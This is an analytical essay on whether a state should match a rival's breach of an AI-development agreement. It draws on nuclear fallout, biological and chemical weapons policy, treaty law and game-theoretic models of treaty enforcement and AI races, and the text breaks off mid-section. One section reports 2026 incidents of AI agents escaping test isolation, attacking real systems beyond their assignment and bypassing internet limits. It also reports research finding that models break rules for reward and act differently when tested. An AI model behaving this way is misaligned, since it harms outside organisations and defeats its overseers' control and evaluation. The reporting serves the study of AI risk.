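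By 1962 officials were trying harder to keep fallout away from American voters. Kennedy had told Seaborg's committee to look for ways to reduce the number of tests and the fallout. When a colonel on the White House staff asked why the government was limiting tests in Nevada so severely, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said the reason was political, because everyone would "squawk about fall-out in their milk". Moving the main series to the Pacific put the people who lived there nearest the danger. Rusk suggested a few early shots in Nevada to answer the charge that the United States was careless with Pacific islanders. The United States held three atmospheric shots and a cratering experiment in Nevada (ICAAD). Kennedy's 1 per cent estimate had covered only the Pacific series.

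Kennedy's government knowingly accepted some harm to its own population to match Soviet testing, then worked to reduce that harm and move part of it elsewhere. AI would therefore not be the first case in which answering in kind directly endangers the responder's own people.

### Why fallout was easier to accept than a loss of control

Fallout built up one test at a time, and Kennedy could have stopped after any of them. The harm from past tests would not have grown without limit, because radioactive material decays. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength in eight days, though some other fallout products take about 30 years. Scientists could also estimate the fallout beforehand from a bomb's size and design and from the weather.

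Test planners sometimes badly misjudged what a bomb would do. In 1954 an American bomb in the Marshall Islands exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, one of the high-altitude tests Brown had wanted most. It left a belt of radiation around the earth that damaged several satellites, including American ones. Both surprises were serious, but neither could have grown into a disaster that killed most of a country's population.

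Kennedy's choice was easier because fallout was expected to kill far fewer people than a nuclear war would. He said he was balancing the hazards of fallout against "the hazards to hundreds of millions of lives" from a decline in American strength. Assuming 2,800 deaths from fallout, the higher of the two rough estimates, and 100 million from a nuclear war, testing would prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it lowered the chance of war by more than about 3 in 100,000. If the estimate of fallout deaths were ten times too low, the required reduction would still be only about 3 in 10,000. Wiesner and Kaysen doubted that the tests would make the country much safer, and Schlesinger thought they might make it less safe, but these objections did not depend on a better estimate of cancers.

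A state deciding whether to match an AI breach would have no such margin, because a loss of control that began in its own laboratories might kill as many people as the danger it was trying to prevent. If the two disasters are equally bad, matching is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than it raises the chance of the other. Nobody can yet estimate either change as well as Kennedy's scientists could estimate fallout.

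## Why states gave up answering biological weapons in kind

In November 1969 President Nixon decided in advance not to answer a biological attack with biological weapons. Kennedy, by contrast, had matched Soviet nuclear tests despite the harm to Americans. Nixon's public reason was that biological weapons might cause epidemics around the world, but his officials' papers suggest that this was only part of the reason. His decision may therefore be a weaker precedent for refusing to match an AI breach than it seems.

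### The right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but left states free to develop, make and store such weapons. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which made the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war used the weapons, its opponent could use them too.

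Many governments spelled this out in reservations, statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would not bind it towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies ignored the ban. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that these reservations and the Protocol's contractual character made it a no-first-use agreement.

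The negotiators left biological weapons out of their draft until the Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, persuaded them to put the weapons back. He warned that armies could not confine an epidemic to a chosen area, and that it would strike soldiers and civilians alike "even against the desire of the belligerents". The final ban covered biological weapons but left states free to retaliate with them. The Netherlands was an early exception. When it joined in 1930, its reservation covered only gas, so it gave up biological retaliation nearly four decades before Nixon did.

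The United States signed the Protocol in 1925, but the Senate did not approve it until the 1970s. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised not to use gas first and threatened "retaliation in kind" against anyone who did. A secret 1959 policy went further and allowed the president to order the use of chemical and biological weapons whenever they would make American forces more effective. The government rescinded that policy in 1963 and put nothing comprehensive in its place.

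### The review of 1969

By 1969 the government was under pressure to decide what these weapons were for. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and several accidents with chemical weapons had alarmed the public. Nixon ordered a review, whose main product was a secret report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969).

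The US biological programme was small. It cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million for chemical warfare, and had only eight aircraft sprayers to deliver its agents. Nixon therefore gave up much less than a state would if it stopped developing its best AI.

The officials doubted that biological retaliation would achieve anything. A country under biological attack would first have to notice the outbreak, establish that it was deliberate and identify the attacker. It would then have to protect its own forces, prepare and deliver a reply, and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, concluded in a summary that retaliation in kind "could not be timely or effective" and would probably achieve no military objective.

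Officials also worried about control. A small quantity of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected. But according to a footnote in the interdepartmental report, tests had shown that the agents could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack, so officials did not all agree about this danger. The report's list of arguments against keeping lethal biological weapons includes uncertain control over the area affected, but not the risk that American retaliation would infect Americans.

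According to the same list, the United States did not need lethal biological weapons to deter a large biological attack. It had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the Council's staff thought biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

Proliferation was another reason for restraint. The Council's staff thought that almost any industrial nation could make biological agents. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. A nuclear power would lose some of its advantage if many states could kill on the same scale.

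The officials also recorded a case for keeping the weapons, which was that they might help deter an attack and were a cheap hedge against a surprise. If the United States closed its production plant, it would need two to three years to make militarily useful quantities again. The Council's staff expected every agency to support keeping only defensive research, except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

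Nixon took the majority's side on 25 November. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and limited future work to defence.

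Three months later he also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Keeping them would have meant keeping some of the biological programme's production plants, and other governments might then have doubted that the programme had ended. The fear of epidemics can't explain this decision, because toxins do not multiply or pass from person to person.

The officials judged that *B*, the benefit of matching, was close to zero, so almost any drawback would have outweighed it. Nixon's decision therefore doesn't show that the danger to itself would keep a state from matching if matching offered a large advantage.

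### Why chemical retaliation survived

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) recorded Nixon's orders to renounce biological weapons entirely but keep chemical weapons, both to deter a chemical attack and "to provide a retaliatory capability if deterrence fails". It also told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", because the two programmes would now be separate.

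Chemical weapons had also harmed the side that owned them. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve agent nearby, and in 1969 a leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa made more than 20 Americans ill. Such accidents are part of *O*, the burden of the responder's own programme. The government responded by tightening its safety rules and developing binary weapons, which keep two relatively harmless chemicals apart until after firing, so that an accident in storage is much less likely to release nerve agent. Nobody had an equivalent design for a living germ, or has one yet for an advanced AI system.

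The two kinds of weapon also differed in military value. Most chemical agents act quickly and over a limited area, so an army can use them on a battlefield. Soldiers who expect a gas attack have to wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slows them down, so if only one side used gas, the other would be at a disadvantage even if few of its soldiers died. The interdepartmental report argued that retaliation would impose the same handicap on the enemy. The Council's staff pointed out that the attacker might need protective clothing anyway to operate near its own gas.

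American intelligence also knew far more about the Soviet chemical threat than the biological one. It had good indications that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war assigned chemical warheads to about a third of the army's tactical missiles and rockets.

Nuclear weapons could serve as a deterrent against both biological and chemical attacks, but they were a better substitute for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A biological attack on cities might kill so many people that a nuclear reply would seem proportionate. Gas on a battlefield was a smaller provocation, and the report warned that a nuclear response to it "could prove too escalatory". The Soviet Union might therefore have doubted a threat of nuclear retaliation for gas. Some officials, however, thought the nuclear threat would be more believable if the United States had no chemical weapons to use instead.

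In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up the option of chemical retaliation once a global ban took effect. The Cold War was over by then, and Moscow had agreed the year before to destroy most of its chemical stocks. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, banned chemical weapons even for retaliation.

### The Soviet breach and the leak at Sverdlovsk

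The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined but, according to the trade publication Infection Control Today, secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a military laboratory had released spores into the air. Meselson was not convinced by the American explanation at first. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the evidence relied too heavily on second-hand reports, and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

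Meselson was able to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would be unlikely to produce that pattern, and the team concluded that the spores had escaped from the military site.

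The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. In 1988 the Soviet government had admitted to 64 deaths, though it still blamed meat. Later writers often give 68. The true number may be higher, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military also hid the cause from local health authorities, who might have saved more people if they had known it.

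Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, told PBS Frontline that the leak happened after workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He said it might have killed hundreds of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the main part of the city. He did not work at the military site, so his account is second-hand.

The victims were citizens of the state that had broken the treaty, and the leak came from the kind of plant the United States would have needed to match the breach. At Fort Detrick, the centre of American biological weapons research, three workers had also died between 1951 and 1964 from infections they caught at work.

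Neither Nixon's example nor the later deaths at Sverdlovsk persuaded Soviet leaders to stop. Alibekov wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. A responding state that hopes an AI accident will frighten a breacher into returning to its cap should expect that the breacher may hide the accident and carry on.

In 1980 Washington asked Moscow about the outbreak, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention. The administration spent more on biological defence but did not restart an offensive programme. Firmer evidence came in 1989, when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a huge secret biological weapons programme. The American and British governments then pressed Gorbachev privately. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged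 that the military had caused the deaths.

By 1992 there was little reason to retaliate, because the Soviet Union no longer existed. The 1980s are more informative. Reagan's government believed that the breach was real and was rapidly building up its forces. In 1987 it resumed production of chemical weapons after an 18-year break. Its decision not to do the same with biological weapons suggests that it agreed with Nixon's officials that these weapons were worth little.

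### What the law allows after a breach

A state may drop a two-party treaty when the other party breaches it, but it has no such right under a treaty with many parties. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, all the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end such a treaty. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty only in relation to the state that broke it. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations towards the other parties too if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

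Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. If one government mistreats prisoners, its enemy may not mistreat prisoners in return, because the duty exists to protect the prisoners.

A state can suspend a tariff agreement with one country and keep trading with the rest as before, but it can't rebuild a biological arsenal with respect to one country only. If the United States had rebuilt its stocks to answer the Soviet Union, it would also have broken its promise to every other party, including states that had done nothing wrong. Article 60 was written with disarmament treaties in mind when it allowed a state to suspend its obligations to all parties after a breach that affects everyone.

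The Biological Weapons Convention seems to rule out even that, because its parties promise never to make the weapons "in any circumstances". But it lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The United States could therefore have withdrawn lawfully in the 1980s and did not, so the law alone can't explain its restraint.

A treaty on AI limits would raise the same difficulty if many states joined it, because a training run started in response to one state's breach could endanger all the others. A treaty between the United States and China alone would fall under the simpler two-party rule, even though an accident might harm countries that had no say in it. But a treaty's own terms on breaches take precedence over Article 60, so negotiators could permit, limit or forbid matching a breach.

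### Whether AI has a substitute deterrent

The United States could do without biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones. People disagree about whether a state that forgoes advanced AI would have an equivalent, and the answer depends on what that state fears.

If the responder fears an attack, its nuclear weapons still offer some protection. A breacher with much better AI would have to consider that the responder could destroy its cities. The protection would weaken if AI helped the breacher find hidden submarines, disrupt the responder's communications or shoot down its missiles. Soviet anthrax could do none of these things, and nobody knows how soon AI could do them or whether the responder would have time to adapt.

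If the responder fears that the breacher will outgrow it economically and scientifically, nuclear weapons are much less help. Few would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a rival's faster growth. The responder might use sanctions or sabotage, but these would have to slow the breacher enough to make up for the responder's own restraint. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins implies an advantage this large. No American official in 1969 thought that the country with the best biological weapons would dominate the rest.

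A nuclear threat cannot deter a loss of control in the breacher's laboratories, because nobody there would choose it. Matching the breach would not prevent such an accident either, unless it persuaded the breacher to return to the cap.

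## Pollution treaties and punishments that hurt the punisher

The United States could give up biological retaliation because it expected to gain almost nothing from it. A government that drops its limits on pollution does gain something, since burning coal is often cheaper than replacing it. But greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so a country that answers a rival's emissions by emitting more also damages its own climate. Economists have found that whether such a threat can hold a treaty together depends largely on how many states have signed.

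### Why polluting in reply can still pay

Suppose a treaty obliges a country to cut its emissions, at a cost of $30 a tonne. Each tonne emitted does $100 of damage worldwide, including $10 to this country (the figures are invented). If its rivals break the treaty and it goes back to polluting, it saves $30 a tonne and suffers $10 of damage from its own emissions, so it is still $20 a tonne better off.

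The $10 belongs in *O*, the burden of the responder's own programme, because the country bears it however its rivals react. Matching therefore harms the responder, as it did with fallout, but the country still does better by matching than by keeping to the limit while others ignore it. Every other country can reason the same way, however, and if they all pollute, each loses far more from the damage than it saves by polluting.

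If each tonne did $40 of damage at home, the country would cut its emissions whatever anyone else did, and nobody would believe its threat to stop cutting them. Similarly, Scott Barrett (1998) argued in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it alone. Those countries could hardly have made a believable threat to start production again. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, instead deters states from staying outside it by restricting trade with them, which is a cross-domain punishment.

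### Threats that everyone would want to cancel

Countries deal with each other year after year, so they can punish this year's cheating next year. In the harshest punishment, which game theorists call the grim strategy, all of them respond to any breach by polluting forever. An analysis published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that in one simple model this strategy could sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, as long as they valued the next period's benefits at least half as much as the present one's.

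The grim threat is credible in the sense that no country would abandon the punishment alone, since none can gain by cutting its emissions while everyone else is polluting. But they would all gain by abandoning it together. The cheat could point this out the day after the breach and propose that everyone forget the breach, and the innocent countries would have good reason to agree.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a general test for agreements between two players. They assumed that players who could negotiate an agreement could also renegotiate it after a breach. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions:

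- No player can ever gain by departing from it alone, even after someone has cheated.
- Nothing it prescribes after one history is worse for every player than what it prescribes after another.

Permanent mutual pollution fails this test because every player would prefer the cooperation that the same agreement prescribes when nobody has cheated. To pass, a punishment must leave at least one player no worse off than forgiveness would, so that someone has a reason to refuse a fresh start. Farrell and Maskin also defined a stronger version, which requires that there be no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement that all the players would rather switch to.

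Farrell and Maskin illustrated the weaker test with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the cheat gets 3. A player who has cheated must then cooperate alone for a while. During this punishment the victim gets 3 a round instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to forgive early. They showed that if both players are patient enough, this punishment can support any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than 0.

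The prospect of renegotiation does more damage in some other games. Farrell and Maskin found that in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they make the same choice, this prospect kept the players from doing any better than they would in a single round.

### Making the offender abate alone

Barrett applied this test to treaties among many states. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses it in one of two models of pollution treaties. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999) uses a simple prisoner's dilemma with any number of players to prove that only a "small" number of states can sustain full cooperation, though how many counts as small depends on the problem.

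In the simplest case of that model, there are *N* identical states. Each gains *b* for every state that abates (cuts its pollution) and pays *c* for its own abatement. (This *b* is unrelated to *B*, the benefit of matching a breach.) Each state would rather leave abatement to the others because *b* is less than *c*, but all of them are better off if everyone abates than if nobody does, because *c* is less than *Nb*.

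Barrett used a punishment called Getting-Even. A state that pollutes while the others abate must then abate alone, while the others pollute, for as many rounds as it cheated. Afterwards everyone goes back to abating.

Suppose there are four states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3. Their payoffs in a single round are as follows.

| What happens | Offender gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four abate | 1 | 1 |
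| The offender pollutes, the others abate | 3 | 0 |
| The offender abates alone | −2 | 1 |
| All four pollute | 0 | 0 |

A state that cheats once and then does penance gets 3 − 2 = 1 over the two rounds, whereas it would have got 2 by keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if it cares about the second round nearly as much as the first. The other three states get 1 each during the penance, the same as they would get by forgiving the offender at once, so they gain nothing by cancelling the punishment.

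In general, each innocent state gets *b* while the offender abates alone and would get *Nb* − *c* if everyone returned to abating immediately. An innocent state is willing to punish only if *b* is at least *Nb* − *c*, so *N* can be at most 1 + *c*/*b*. Barrett's 1998 draft gives the limit as (*b* + *c*)/*d*, where *d* is the benefit a state gets from each abater when it also abates. If that benefit is the same whether or not the state abates, *d* equals *b* and the two formulas agree.

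With *b* at 1 and *c* at 3, the limit is four states. If a fifth joined, forgiveness would be worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each innocent state, while the penance would still be worth only 1. The innocent states would forgive, and a state thinking of cheating would know that in advance.

Three states would be too few, because if all three abated, each would gain 3 − 3 = 0 from the treaty. For any *b* and *c*, only one whole number of states is large enough for cooperation to be worthwhile and small enough for the punishment to be credible. At that number, no state gains more than *b* from the treaty.

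This is why Barrett concluded that large treaties can sustain full cooperation only when they achieve little. In one of his examples, 150 states can sustain it when *b* is 1 and *c* is 149, so each state spends 149 to receive 150. The same pattern appears in FAO's analysis, where each extra unit of abatement brings a smaller benefit than the last. In one set of its figures, the largest workable treaty grew from 67 countries to 102 as the gains from cooperating fell by more than half.

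### Why two states are a special case

With two states, the innocent one will punish if *b* is at least 2*b* − *c*, which is the same as saying that *c* is at least *b*. The model already assumes this, so the condition always holds. (The 1998 draft prints the inequality for two states the wrong way round, but its own assumptions give this result.)

Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 3. If both states abate, each gets 1. If the offender abates alone, the victim gets 2, so it is better off during the penance than it was before the breach. The victim is also the only state that could forgive the offender. In larger treaties, innocent states lose the benefit of one another's abatement while they punish, which can't happen when the victim has only one partner. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, called the difference between two players and three "huge".

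The penance works only if the offender accepts it. In this example, the offender gets −1 in the round when it abates alone and 1 in every later round. If it keeps refusing, both states pollute and both get 0. Accepting is worthwhile if the offender values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A government that expects to lose power soon, or to be much stronger by the next round, may refuse. A later section covers whether a state that had broken an AI agreement would accept such a penance.

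If the offender refuses to do penance, the victim should still pollute, because it gets 0 by matching the offender and would get −1 by abating alone. But the punishment now hurts both sides, and both would gain by starting over without any penance. The victim has to decide whether holding out will make the offender give in, and the model does not specify how long it should wait.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, required a country that missed its target in one period to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, criticised this rule because it could push total cuts above the level that was best for everyone, which would give all the parties a reason to renegotiate.

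In December 2011, when its emissions were far above its Kyoto target, Canada announced that it was leaving the treaty. Its environment minister said that meeting the target could have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad. By leaving, Canada also avoided the penalty for missing the target.

Some legal scholars think this approach gives too much weight to punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that treaties seldom provide for sanctions and that states mostly comply anyway. Barrett replied that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the lack of sanctions in practice proves little. He also modelled a world in which every state complies with every treaty it signs. States could still refuse to sign, and when *d* equals *b*, the limit on full cooperation was again 1 + *c*/*b*. Even a strong habit of compliance would not have kept Canada in the Kyoto Protocol,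 because the treaty allowed it to leave.

### Punishing with less pollution

Barrett's penance does a lot of damage while it lasts. In the four-state example, three states pollute to punish one. Later economists looked for gentler punishments, and some of these also allow larger treaties.

A treaty could let only some of the innocent states pollute in response to a breach. Suppose there are ten states, with *b* still at 1 and *c* at 3. Each gets 7 if all of them abate. After a breach, three innocent states pollute for one round while the offender and the other six abate. The offender gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the punishment round. The three polluters get 7, the same as they would get by forgiving the offender, so they have no reason to call off the punishment.

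The six innocent states that keep abating get only 4 each and would rather forgive. Under the weak test, their objection doesn't matter because renegotiation has to benefit everyone. Barrett considered partial punishments in an appendix and rejected them because he required that no innocent state want to renegotiate. He also argued that letting these states pay one another would not make partial punishments work. In this example, the six could easily pay the three to forgive.

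Using the weak test, Asheim and Holtsmark found in *Pareto-efficient climate agreements* that an efficient climate agreement can always be renegotiation-proof if the countries are patient enough, a much more hopeful conclusion than Barrett's. Barrett's limit on the number of countries therefore depends partly on how easily the innocent states can bargain among themselves after a breach. The dispute does not affect treaties between two states, because a breach leaves only one innocent party.

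Heitzig and colleagues proposed a punishment that adds no pollution. Suppose three countries have each promised to cut 10 units, and one cuts only 7. The next year, its obligation might rise to 14 while the other two have theirs reduced to 8 each. The total is still 30, but the innocent countries save money at the offender's expense. If the offender falls short again, its share rises further. Heitzig and colleagues proved that this strategy survives renegotiation under certain conditions, including that every country faces the same cost for one more unit of cuts, as it would in an efficient market for emission permits. The total stays at 30 only if the offender makes the extra cuts, so a state that refuses can still cause more pollution.

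There is little direct evidence that people behave as Barrett's model predicts. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested it in a laboratory game played for money. The model implies that more players should contribute when contributing costs more, because the punishment is then more credible, and that group size should make no difference. Instead, higher costs cut the share of players who contributed by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, and larger groups contributed somewhat more. Explaining the Getting-Even strategy to the players did not change this pattern. Individuals playing for small sums may behave differently from governments, but the results are a reason not to treat the model's exact limit on the number of participants as a forecast.

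The model also leaves out features that would matter to a real responder. It assumes that states are identical and that they notice cheating immediately and at no cost. In the model, the harm from one round of pollution ends with that round, whereas carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries. A real state that polluted for a few years to punish a rival would still suffer some of the damage after the two resumed cooperating.

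### Tariffs as retaliation

Trade retaliation also hurts the state that imposes it, because tariffs raise prices for its own consumers and firms. Unlike pollution, tariffs can be aimed at one offender. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a member that has won a dispute raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser does not change its policy. In 2009 it authorised Brazil to retaliate against the United States over illegal cotton subsidies, and in March 2010 Brazil published a list of about 100 American products that would face higher tariffs. The tariffs never took effect. In April the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to settle the case. The two governments had replaced a punishment that would have hurt both with one that only the offender paid for, much as Farrell and Maskin's theory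 would suggest. But the United States kept most of its cotton subsidies for several years while it was paying Brazil, so the threat did not end the breach quickly.

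## How much danger a second racing state adds

A state that goes back to racing for frontier AI has no estimate of how much risk this adds for itself, whereas a country that goes back to burning coal can roughly estimate the damage to its own climate. The added risk from racing can be small even when the total danger is enormous.

### When a second programme makes a difference

Suppose, for illustration, that the breacher's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries, and that a matching programme by the responder would have the same chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent, so matching adds 9 percentage points. If the breacher's chance were 80 per cent, matching would add only 2 points, because a catastrophe would probably happen anyway. In general, matching adds *k* × (1 − *h*), where *h*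 is the breacher's chance of causing a catastrophe and *k* is the responder's.

Someone who thinks that one state racing alone would almost certainly end in catastrophe has little reason to oppose racing in response on the grounds that it adds risk, because there is little risk left to add. The exception is if something can still stop the state that broke the agreement.

The two programmes might also affect each other. If the breacher hurried because the responder was catching up, and this raised the breacher's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 13 per cent, matching the breach would add nearly 12 percentage points to the total risk instead of 9.

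Both programmes might instead fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody's methods for controlling advanced AI work. Then either both programmes end in catastrophe or neither does. Each still carries a 10 per cent risk, but the second adds nothing to the total. Real programmes probably share some causes of failure, such as common training methods, but not others, such as a careless operator.

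*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies in which a disaster at any one ruins them all. When each company's programme carried its own fixed hazard, total risk rose as the number of companies went from one to five, even though each company could slow down as others joined. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the result covers only the cases Gan calculated, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

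### Accidents in the responder's own laboratories

Several incidents in 2026 bear on how well developers control the systems they are building. The best documented is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and more than half joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

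OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

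The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a simulation when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No real system was at risk, and the public version of Astra has the safeguards on.

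Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite incident reports by OpenAI, METR and AISI as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward, the training signal that measures how well a model has done. They add that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

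So developers do not fully contain their systems, even while testing them. A responder's laboratories would presumably start with the same weaknesses and then be ordered to hurry. But *k* cannot be estimated from these incidents, because the harm was limited and nobody has published a count of the tests in which agents stayed contained. Nor do the incidents show that racing was the cause. A company with no competitors could also misconfigure a test, and there is no such company at the frontier for comparison.

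The developers' own risk ratings don't measure the danger a second racing state adds either. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale for cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, though without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These ratings describe what a model could do in the wrong hands or without restraints, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe or how that likelihood would change if a second state joined the race.

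### Cutting safety to keep up

The responder's decision to race could also make the breacher's programme more dangerous, if each side skimps on precautions to stay ahead of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a reason to expect this in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work). If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it. They will then know less about safety when any given level of capability arrives.

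They also point out that much safety research consists of measuring whether a model has become too dangerous. Such measurements are little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work, so slower development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but note that some dangers need political remedies. Better models don't enable a parliament to pass a law, or two governments to settle a dispute, twice as fast.

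*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first.

The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels make no difference, because the race is over.

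A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, the following happens:

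- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n* on average.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* at 1, the formula gives these results:

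| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, a team with no rival gains nothing by cutting safety, so it would choose complete safety and cause no disaster. In the upper left case, adding a second team therefore raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. This is weaker support for the claim that matching is dangerous than it seems, because it depends on the assumption that a lone team has no reason to hurry. A state that has just broken a treaty might well hurry even if no other state is racing, to finish before the other side finds out or retaliates. If so, some of the danger attributed to the second team would exist without it.

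The model is more useful for showing what makes a race worse. Higher enmity makes it worse because teams will risk more to keep a rival from winning, and a breach would probably raise enmity whatever the responder did next. A low *μ* also makes it worse, because the teams' capabilities are then close together and a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then need to gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. This doesn't help a responder, whose choice is between one racing team and two, because a lone team is always perfectly safe in this model.

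### The race experiment of July 2026

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a rival can cut corners. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

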